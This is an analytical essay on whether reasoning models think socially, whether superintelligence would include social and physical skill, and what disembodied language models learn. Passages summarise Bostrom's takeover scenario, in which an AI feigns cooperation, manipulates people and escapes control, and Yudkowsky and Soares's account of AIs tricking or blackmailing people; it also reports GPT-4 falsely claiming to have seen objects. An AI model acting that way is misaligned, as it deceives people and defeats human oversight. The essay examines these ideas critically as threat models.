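In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave several models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. They mainly compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary LLM of the same size built from the same base model. They used another LLM to look for signs of conversation in the models' working. With the problem and the length of the working held constant, R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than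 V3's to include a question followed by its answer, 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective, and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. On one chemistry problem, objections repeatedly interrupted R1's working, while V3's went straight to a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues describe R1's reasoning as a "society of thought" among voices with different personalities and expertise. To check that an LLM could count voices, they gave it transcripts of public debates without the speakers' names, and its counts matched the true numbers fairly closely. But a debate has a true number of speakers, while someone who mutters "wait, that can't be right" over a crossword is still one person. No test on debates can show whether R1's reasoning is more like several people talking or one person talking to themselves.

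To test whether conversation causes better reasoning, they used a smaller model trained to imitate R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations, and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the pattern raised the share of correct answers from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and weakening it lowered the share to 23.8 percent.

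The effect is impressive, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. When Kim and colleagues strengthened other conversational patterns, picked at random, the improvement was only about 4 percentage points larger than with random patterns unrelated to conversation, so most of the gain depended on this particular pattern. Strengthening it also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. Perhaps surprise helps because it makes the model stop and check, which a solitary thinker can do too. In their statistical analysis, checking and three similar habits account for only about a fifth of the effect, but the rest needn't be social either, since it includes anything those four measures missed.

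They also ran a reinforcement-learning experiment on a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions. They rewarded it for correct answers and correct formatting, but not for conversation. Over 250 rounds of training, its accuracy on the arithmetic game rose from almost nothing to about 58 percent. It increasingly asked itself questions and raised objections, though it rarely reconciled the opposing views.

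Finally, they trained some models on examples written as dialogues and others on the same problems written as monologues, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. After 40 rounds, the dialogue version of one small model got about 38 percent right and the monologue version 28 percent. For another small model, the scores after 150 rounds were 40 percent and 18 percent. This is their best evidence that the dialogue form itself helps, because the problems and answers were identical. However, it mainly shows faster learning, since a version of the first model with no special preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

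These experiments trained models far smaller than R1 to solve arithmetic puzzles and to tell true headlines from false ones. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 444*, Clark (2026) wondered why researchers at Google hadn't studied Google's own models.

If the findings hold up, they count against the forecast that Evans and colleagues base on them. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion, but in both cases it takes place inside a single model. Mercier and Sperber's theory implies that a reasoner needs an opponent, and R1 apparently gets some of the benefit of one by supplying its own. Someone who thinks reasoning is social can therefore still expect a single system to reason very well.

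But an inner debate can't do everything a society does, because the voices have all learned from the same text. If that text said that cassava needs no preparation, the sceptical voice would share the mistake, and discussion wouldn't correct it. In a real village, some people have eaten the root unprepared and become ill. Arguing with oneself can expose a faulty step in a proof, but it can't supply an observation that nobody has made. A single model can therefore more plausibly replace the debate within a society than the process by which many people try different things and pass on what worked.

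Researchers could test how much this matters by giving the same computing power to one model that debates with itself, to many copies of it, and to a group of models with different training. The problems would need to involve gathering new information as well as reasoning. If the mixed group kept a clear lead as the models improved, Evans and colleagues would have better evidence for a plural explosion than the experiment they now rely on. If the lead shrank, that would suggest that a single system can provide the benefits of a society.

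## The view that superintelligence would include social and physical skill

Defenders of the idea of superintelligence often reply that critics have the wrong kind of intelligence in mind. They say they never took "intelligence" to mean just being good at chess and examinations. A machine that was good only at those things, and had no body and no friends, might indeed achieve little.

### Charisma and kidneys

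Yudkowsky gave this reply in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He had noticed that people's first reaction to the word "intelligence" often predicts what they will think of the Singularity. Many think of "booksmarts" and picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. They object that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain", in Yudkowsky's words. Others object that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money. Yudkowsky answers that human minds invented both, and that money works only because people keep believing in it.

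Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the point in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that charismatic politicians and pop stars often do better in life than nerds, but they use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice, including an orator's power to move a crowd to tears and a soldier's skill in aiming a rifle.

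*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page of the supplement, suggests a way to recognise a mind much better than one's own. When Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, makes a move that looks bad, a sensible opponent doubts her own analysis and looks for what she has missed. The page calls Alice "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob, within a domain, if Bob can't predict any way in which Alice is failing to get what she wants. Carlsen merits this deference only at chess. To count as superintelligent in the defenders' sense, a machine would also have to merit it in other domains, such as salary negotiation.

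This answers the complaint that Singularitarians have forgotten about social skill. But the joke about kidneys overlooks what an orator needs besides a brain to control her performance: a voice, a face and a crowd that has some reason to listen. A machine could produce a voice and a face, but it might have more trouble getting people to listen. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes more from authority and trust than from individual brilliance.

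### Social skill in Bostrom's account

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people in almost every area. He named social skills among those areas, along with wisdom and creativity in science. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he again listed social intuition and wisdom alongside book-smarts.

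In 1998 he refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but he didn't regard them as intellects, and at many tasks they are worse than one brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made more room for groups. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his three forms:

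- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It is best at work that divides into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence does things that people in practice can't do at all, much as people do things that other animals can't.

According to the summary, a single fast system could probably do anything a comparable group could, while spending less time on communication. Groups often contain people with different knowledge, but on this view a fast system could try different approaches one after another. That would work for a proof, but less well for the cassava recipe, which depended on many people eating the root over many years.

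*Superintelligence 8* also summarises six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom says would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants. The others are strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. To have one of these superpowers, the AI must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area.

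In his takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. It can't ignore other people during the secret stage, because it depends on them believing it. But most of its social behaviour is deception. Social intelligence also includes cooperating with others and living among them, which a list of skills for seizing power would naturally leave out. Critics who think these writers have a thin view of ordinary life could fairly cite the list as evidence.

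### Acting through people, money and machines

In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky also mocks the idea that an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet until somebody built it a robot body. Our ancestors had soft fingers, too weak to break a tree and far too large to handle DNA. They couldn't produce steel or melt metal with their bodies. Yet their descendants make steel and edit genes, because people used simple tools to make better ones.

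The comparison is incomplete, because people started with hands and used them at every stage, while a program on a server needs a substitute. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several. An AI could pay people, trick them, blackmail them or just ask for help. It could do any job that people do remotely. It could hack into robots or persuade people to let it control them, or a company might put it in charge of some. They think even a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

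An AI could have an electronic device built without an arm of its own. It could earn money by writing software, send a design to a manufacturer, and hire an engineer to assemble the parts. The engineer could send back photographs and measurements, which the AI would use to correct the design. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* makes the related point that people already operate factories, control robots and perform surgery from a distance. If a surgeon at a console is doing physical work, a machine that sent the same signals would be too.

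But somebody who hires a surgeon gets the benefit of a physical skill without having it. The engineer in the example may know how to seat a delicate part without being able to explain how, which is the kind of knowledge Polanyi described. An AI that relies on her can change the physical world without having her skill. That may be enough to make it dangerous, but it doesn't show that the AI exceeds people in nearly every field.

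Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. These bosses show that people can give effective orders without being present, but most of them had built their organisations and reputations before prison, whereas an AI would have to start without either.

Their early examples involve large language models. Several models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back. These cases show that text can get people to turn up somewhere or to protest, but a misprint in a local newspaper could also draw a crowd. The parade in particular is weak evidence of social skill, because nobody had to overcome any resistance.

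### A formula for general ability

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without assuming a human body or way of thinking. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

To turn this into mathematics, they imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. A negotiation can take the same form, with offers as actions, the other side's replies as observations, and the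 value of the deal as the reward.

The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where

- *π* is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far;
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward;
- Σ means adding up over every environment in a set *E*, which contains all those that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
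- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment;
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment;
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight the environment gets, which halves with every extra bit;
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The set *E* is infinite, so the environments can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits those numbers equally well and gives 58. That would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

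*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One reason for doubt is that the razor is a rule for which explanation a learner should prefer. It doesn't rank tasks by importance, and a simple game may matter much less than a complicated marriage.

The measure gives low scores to the kind of narrow specialist critics have in mind. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

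*Disentangling competence and intelligence* asks whether an agent that loses its legs becomes less intelligent, since it can then achieve fewer goals. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent is only the rule for choosing actions, so its legs belong to the environment and losing them doesn't change its intelligence score. The measure therefore counts skill in controlling a body without requiring the agent to have one.

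### How much does a negotiation count?

Suppose there are only two environments, a puzzle and a negotiation. The shortest program for the puzzle is 2 bits long, so the puzzle's weight is 2^(−2), or 0.25. The shortest program for the negotiation is 3 bits long, so the negotiation's weight is 2^(−3), or 0.125. Agent A solves the puzzle perfectly but negotiates poorly. Agent B is fairly good at the puzzle and very good at negotiating.

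| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in the puzzle | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Expected reward in the negotiation | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Υ if the negotiation takes 3 bits | 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.275 | 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.2875 |
| Υ if the negotiation takes 5 bits | about 0.256 | about 0.203 |

B is more intelligent if the negotiation takes 3 bits. If it takes 5 bits, the negotiation's weight falls to about 0.031 and A is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. Going from 3 bits to 4 would also reverse the order.

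The number of bits depends on the language the program is written in. A language with a built-in command for "a merchant who haggles" can describe the negotiation very briefly, while another may have to define the merchant from scratch. Changing languages can add only a limited number of bits, because one can always put a translator in front of the original program. But that limit can easily exceed the two bits that reversed the order here. Legg and Hutter admit that agents' relative intelligence can change with the choice of language, which they call the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple, but they acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant solution.

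Real negotiations make the problem worse, because describing a person takes many bits. If a negotiation took 100 bits to describe, its weight would be less than one part in 10^30, and skill at it would hardly affect the score. Legg and Hutter could answer that an agent which learns well in simple environments would probably learn to negotiate too. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which abilities occur together, not part of the formula. Legg and Hutter also suspect that people might not score very highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Yudkowsky's model of intelligence is "a human being, period", so the two definitions could rank the same machine quite differently.

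### What the definition leaves open

If I define a super-athlete as somebody who beats the best specialists in nearly every sport, then a super-athlete can lift enormous weights and run a very fast marathon. That doesn't mean any training programme will produce one, or that a coach who has trained a great sprinter is halfway to producing one.

Defenders reply that if intelligence means whatever achieves goals, and many goals involve people, then a superintelligence must be good with people. This is true by definition, but it does not show that the process which makes machines good at mathematics and programming will also make them good with people and objects. A critic who says that a disembodied machine could never learn to comfort a frightened child is denying this second claim, so the definition does not answer her.

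*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, accuses Bostrom of shifting between three meanings of "intelligence". The broadest is the ability to do most or all of the mental work people can do. A machine with this ability would very likely have all six superpowers, but rapid self-improvement looks doubtful because the machine would have many separate abilities to improve. The second is a single quantity rather like IQ. An increase in that quantity could speed up its own growth, but a machine with a high score might lack charm, or even skill at building AI. The third is skill at prediction and planning, which, according to the essay, would help with the superpowers but not be enough for them.

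A reader of the essay replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once, so an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. That seems right, since an explosion requires only that each machine be better than the last at whatever AI design involves. But designing a better machine may not involve much social skill, so it is less certain that a superintelligence would have it.

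Yudkowsky and Soares are more consistent. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they define intelligence as whatever predicts the world and steers it towards chosen outcomes, just as an engine is whatever turns other forms of energy into motion. They don't mind if readers use the word differently. On this view, charisma is prediction and steering applied to people. A good salesman foresees how a customer will react and chooses his words accordingly. But one of their own examples is Stockfish, a program that steers chess games better than any human and has no social skill. They need a further reason to expect more general machines to have it.

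### Reasons to expect the skills together

Their oldest reason is the precedent of human intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". Evolution didn't prepare people for vaccines or aeroplanes, so whatever the trick is, it must be very general. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* similarly argues that humans dominate other species because of a few distinctive mental capabilities, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas.

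This is good evidence that one kind of brain can support a great range of skills, but weaker evidence that the skills must come together. Humans differ from mice in many ways, including their hands and their long childhoods, so we can't learn from the comparison which differences the skills depend on. Comparing people with each other is more informative, and the defenders have already agreed that brilliant engineers can have very poor social skills. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, adds that a much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power, and he wonders whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. One participant in the reading group suggested that humans' advantage may have come from better cultural transmission and not general intelligence, which is close to Henrich's view.

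Bostrom also argues that a machine could acquire the skills it lacks. His three forms of superintelligence are initially good at different tasks, but each could eventually build the others. In the same way, an AI that excelled at AI research could give itself social skills. This is plausible because engineers already build machines that can do things the engineers can't. Deep Blue's designers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, but they could easily test whether the machine could. Social skills would be harder to test, because an AI would have to deal with strangers over time to learn whether it had gained their lasting trust.

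Legg and Hutter offer a more theoretical argument. Their ideal agent, AIXI, considers every environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that it approaches the best possible performance wherever a general agent can do so. In principle, then, a single method could learn both to solve puzzles and to deal with people. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, and the proof doesn't show which of its abilities a machine that only approximates it would keep.

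The best of the arguments concerns training. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that predictions have an objective score. Suppose an AI thinks it 80 percent likely that the sky is blue. If its reward is the probability it gave to the right answer, then claiming to be certain earns 0.8 on average, while honesty earns only 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. (They give 0.64, which omits the second term.) So this reward teaches it to exaggerate. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the AI's average score when it reports *p* for something with a true chance of *q* is

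*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. The AI now does best by reporting what it believes.

The same rule works for the colour of the sky, the path of a falling cup and an angry customer's next sentence. Learning to predict all of them pushes a system to model weather, objects and people, even if nobody decides to teach it social skills. Yudkowsky and Soares add that more computing power and data may correct its remaining mistakes automatically. Unlike the joke about kidneys, this account includes a process that could produce the skills.

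An AI's ability to predict people is limited to what its data cover, and a transcript of an argument leaves out the slammed door. To go from predicting people to influencing them, an AI could draft 10,000 letters, predict the reader's response to each, and send the one with the best predicted result. But choosing the best of so many predictions tends to pick out ones that are too optimistic. The chosen letter may be excellent, or the AI may have badly misjudged its effect, and it can find out only by sending letters to real people and seeing what they do.

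Yudkowsky and Soares say that today's robots seem to be limited more by their software than by their hardware, and that impressive recent progress has come from training in high-speed simulations. Such training lets an AI practise physical skills quickly, though the value of the practice depends on how accurate the simulation is.

Good's intelligence explosion could still happen if superintelligence did not include social and physical skill. His argument requires little more than a machine that is superb at designing other machines, and such a machine might be clumsy and tactless. The defenders could then keep much of their warning about dangerous machines, but they would have to give up the reply that superintelligence would include these skills.

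## What systems without bodies have learned, and what they still lack

John Locke thought a man born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow and still believe yellow is a texture. If he was right, some knowledge comes only through the matching sense, and a language model that has read about flowers but never seen or smelled one can't know much about them. Researchers can now test claims like this by studying language models, robots, and people who lack a sense or a limb.

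### Colour without sight

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people who were born blind with 20 sighted people. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers counted how many people in each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted participants put pigs with flamingos and polar bears with swans, but blind participants formed no such groups.

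Perhaps blind people simply remember what sighted people tell them. In that case they should do best on whatever sighted people describe most consistently. The researchers measured consistency with Simpson's diversity index, which in its usual form is

*D* = Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of descriptions and *nᵢ* is the number that use a particular wording. It gives the chance that two descriptions picked at random are the same. Sighted people's descriptions of their piles scored 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and only 0.11 for shape. So the blind participants differed most from the sighted on the very property that sighted people find easiest to put into words.

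They seem instead to have inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that bats are mammals that fly can infer that a bat has fur and is shaped rather like a bird. This works badly for colour, because closely related animals can differ in colour, as polar bears and brown bears do.

The blind participants' knowledge was also coarser. As a group, they ranked animals by size in almost the same order as sighted people, but their individual rankings agreed only about 50 percent with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 81 percent for sighted individuals. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports, for example, that both groups judged elephants larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

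A person can understand colour without being sure what colour a flamingo is. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) is a later study of the subject from Bedny's group. According to a National Eye Institute summary (2021), people born blind understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also knew that two cars could easily be different colours.

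Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, consider colour an especially good test of whether a concept needs the matching sense. A blind person could understand "glimmer" partly through touch, since things that glimmer are usually smooth, but nothing feels or sounds like red. Some blind people might invent a substitute, like the man in Locke who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet, but brain scans suggest that they don't usually think about colour this way. When people judged how similar colours were, brain activity reflected the similarities in the visual cortex of sighted people and in a region associated with language in blind people. Scans show only what accompanies a thought, but some blind people also arrange colours in nearly the same wheel as sighted people do. Together, these results are strong evidence that people can reason about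 colour without ever having seen it.

Whether a mind needs a body of some sort is a different matter, because blind people still touch things, walk around and get hungry.

### People born without hands

In one common test, participants see a picture of a rotated hand and say whether it is a left or right hand. Most people take longer when their own hand would be hard to twist into the position shown, which suggests they solve the problem by imagining the movement.

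People born without one or both hands can do the test, though they typically take about a second longer than others. Some people born without arms also slow down for the awkward positions, although they have never had hands to put in those positions. Ostarek and Bottini report smaller differences in more complex tasks. When people born without hands watch somebody reach for an object, their eyes move ahead to where the hand is going. They also understand and remember hand actions about as well as anyone else, though one study found them worse at keeping particular actions in mind for a short time.

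Ostarek and Bottini point out that a bodily process may contribute to thinking in people who have it without being necessary for thinking. The results from people born without hands are strong evidence against the claim that people must be able to imagine performing an action to understand it. They don't rule out that understanding an action requires some bodily experience of it, since these people have watched others use their hands all their lives.

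The same problem limits what anyone can learn from more severe disability. The Irish writer Christy Brown, who was born with cerebral palsy, could control little of his body apart from his left foot, which he used to write his books. His life shows how little movement a powerful mind needs. But he could see, and he grew up listening to a large family. No human being has ever lived without a body, so evidence about people can't settle whether a body is necessary for intelligence.

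### The sentence about the pen

Human studies can show whether people with ordinary bodies use them to think. In one of the best-known, from 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand toward or away from the body. People moved faster toward themselves after a sentence like "Art handed you the pen", and faster away after one like "You handed Art the pen". The effect was 155 milliseconds, in an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. This suggested that understanding the sentence involved preparing the movement.

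Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with Glenberg taking part. They recruited 1,492 people and kept 1,278 after exclusions. They had said in advance that they would treat any effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, before native English speakers began to move.

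| | Hand moves toward the body | Hand moves away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes action toward the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes action away from the listener | 1,941 | 1,942 |

If the theory were right, the times would be shorter when the directions match. But the times for the two matching conditions add up to 3,870 milliseconds, the same total as for the two mismatched ones. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

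*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers in this field, replies that the average hides a split in the results. In almost every laboratory they had two peaks, as if one group of people showed the expected effect and another its opposite. The paper also points out that the procedure was complicated, because participants had to decide on every trial whether to respond and in which direction. This may be right, but an effect that can go either way supports the theory only if researchers can predict who will show which version.

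The failed replication weakens the case that movement contributes to understanding. It has no bearing on whether movement is necessary for understanding, because even a successful replication would have shown only a contribution. Morey and colleagues say that the failure doesn't affect the evidence from brain-imaging studies or from behavioural studies that use other methods. Other evidence for the theory has also been challenged. Many researchers reported that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, have particular difficulty with action words, but a team that committed to its plan in advance and matched its sentences more carefully found no evidence of this.

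Experiments that interfere with the senses have produced better results. In one that Ostarek and Bottini describe, 205 people judged whether words named living things while also doing a visual task with shapes. The more a word's meaning depended on visual experience, the more the visual task interfered. The shapes were meaningless, so they are unlikely to have interfered by bringing other concepts to mind. Sighted people evidently use vision when they think about things they have seen, even though blind people can think about many of the same things without it.

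### What language models pick up about the senses

A language model lacks even the senses that a blind person has. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and OpenAI's GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects probably has. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and bright colours are useful for only one object in each pair.

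Everyone gave the fairy-tale book more colours. Sighted people mentioned books they owned, while blind people reasoned about the maker's purpose, for example that colours get a child's attention. Individual sighted people's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a larger sighted group, and individual blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of either sighted or blind people. GPT-4 agreed fairly well with the blind participants (0.60), but not reliably with the sighted ones (0.23), on how much the items in each pair differed in colourfulness. It explained one of its answers about manuals with "Most I've seen usually have a base color", and this claim to visual experience is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of how it reached an answer.

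Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, ran a much larger comparison. They used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales:

- Seven scales named no particular sense or body part. They covered things like how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word's meaning is.
- Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body. People rated, for instance, how much they experience a flower by smelling it.
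- Five concerned action with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, four times each, then tested whether each model agreed with a person as closely as another person would. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales (four models on seven scales), but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for action.

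They also compared how whole groups of words fit together. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles when one takes taste and appearance into account too. If *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are two words' ratings on scale *i*, the distance between the words is

√(Σ (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²)

A model that has learned the human pattern should place the same words close together as people do. OpenAI's models did this only slightly worse for words rated on the senses than for words rated on the general scales, but much worse for words rated on action. Google's models did much worse on both the senses and action.

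Xu and colleagues then compared GPT-4 and Gemini with their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, to examine the effect of training on images. They assumed that only the newer models had been trained on images as well as text. The more closely people's ratings linked a scale to vision, the more the newer model tended to improve on its predecessor. This relation accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement between OpenAI's models and 26 percent between Google's. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because people can often see how something would feel.

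But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on pictures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pictures. Researchers also disagree about what GPT-4 learned from, since Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text.

GPT-4 also had all six successes on the sensory and action scales. On the scale for hands and arms, its ratings agreed with a typical person's better than another person's did. Some of the gap in the older models therefore came from poor learning, not from the lack of a body. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rest may arise because people seldom write about how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends more on experience. Newer and larger models come closer to human ratings when asked directly about the senses, but when they produce words freely, they still don't draw on sensory associations as people do.

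The ratings measure resemblance to people, and a machine could disagree with them about how the torso relates to flowers and still be excellent at botany. The ratings do suggest that text is an inefficient way to learn. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A child learns what a flower is with much less reading, which supports the view that a body helps with learning.

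### Theorems and unfamiliar games

Tests of what models can do bear more directly on superintelligence. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Epoch later corrected many of the problems, so later scores aren't strictly comparable. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set of 43. The model then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

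Mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking, and a set of prepared problems can't test that ability. Some theorists of embodiment trace even mathematical ideas to bodily experience, such as collecting objects or moving along a path. They may be right about how people came to have those ideas, but Astra's results show that a system can use them extremely well without such experience.

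Mathematics might be a special case, since so much of it is in writing. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of learning by acting. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent when the games came out in March.

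In September the foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model each new state of the game, records earlier moves and carries out the action the model chooses. The lower score used a standard harness that is the same for every company's model, so it is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher score used a harness with OpenAI's own methods for managing a long record. Astra's score rose because of better record-keeping, without the addition of a new sense or a limb.

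Ma and Narayanan argued that a system could learn about cause and effect by acting in a digital environment with consistent rules, and these scores are good evidence for that. A critic can object that the games have only a few buttons and no friction. A critic can also object that a figure the player moves around a maze counts as a simulated body, though by that standard a program in a data centre could have a body too.

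Bakshi rejects this kind of evidence because he thinks better scores on existing tests don't show that a machine meets the requirements of general intelligence. He is right that no test covers everything. But by his own rule, something is a requirement only if a system without it would fail across some substantial class of tasks. Research-level mathematics and unfamiliar games seemed likely examples until this year, so anyone defending the requirement now has to name other tasks.

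A more serious objection is that the models learned from people who have bodies. Their text came from writers with eyes and hands, and leading models have also trained on photographs that people took from particular places. This supports the claim that bodies are part of the history of the intelligence we know, but learning from people with bodies doesn't give a model a body.

### Why a cup is harder than a theorem

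Moravec's paradox, which he stated in the 1980s, is that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult but extremely hard to make one see and move as well as a one-year-old. Like Brooks, he attributed this to evolution, which has had far longer to perfect perception and movement than abstract reasoning.

Recognising faces is an ancient ability too, yet computers became very good at it once researchers had millions of labelled photographs. This suggests that the supply of data matters at least as much as an ability's age. People have published an enormous amount of mathematics for computers to learn from, but no comparable written record exists of how hard each finger presses when someone holds a cup.

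Brooks made a similar argument in September 2025, in an essay called "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity". It goes roughly like this:

1. Companies were trying to teach humanoid robots to use their hands mainly by training them on videos of people at work.
2. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light contact, and a person with numbed fingertips fumbles badly when trying to light a match.
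3. Machines learned to recognise speech and images from data that engineers already knew how to record. No comparable technology exists for recording touch.
4. So more video won't produce dexterous robots, however much money companies spend on it.

Step 2 is true of people, but robots might do some of the same tasks in other ways. For about two decades, surgeons using the da Vinci robot couldn't feel what its instruments touched, and they learned to stitch by watching how the tissue moved, although they had already learned to handle things with their own hands. Brooks's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slow progress from video alone, but it doesn't show that a robot must have a human sense of touch.

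Promotional videos don't prove what robots can do, because a company can speed up the film, choose the best attempt or have a person off camera steer the robot. In 2025, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tested a household humanoid called NEO, which took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A human operator supplied the intelligence by controlling it throughout, so NEO's body or the operator's controls must have slowed it down.

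The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge showed the opposite problem. Researchers led by a group at Stanford set 50 household tasks for a simulated robot, such as picking up rubbish, and supplied 10,000 recordings of people steering the robot through them, which showed that its body was capable of the tasks. Yet the winning program, working without human help, scored only 26 percent, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

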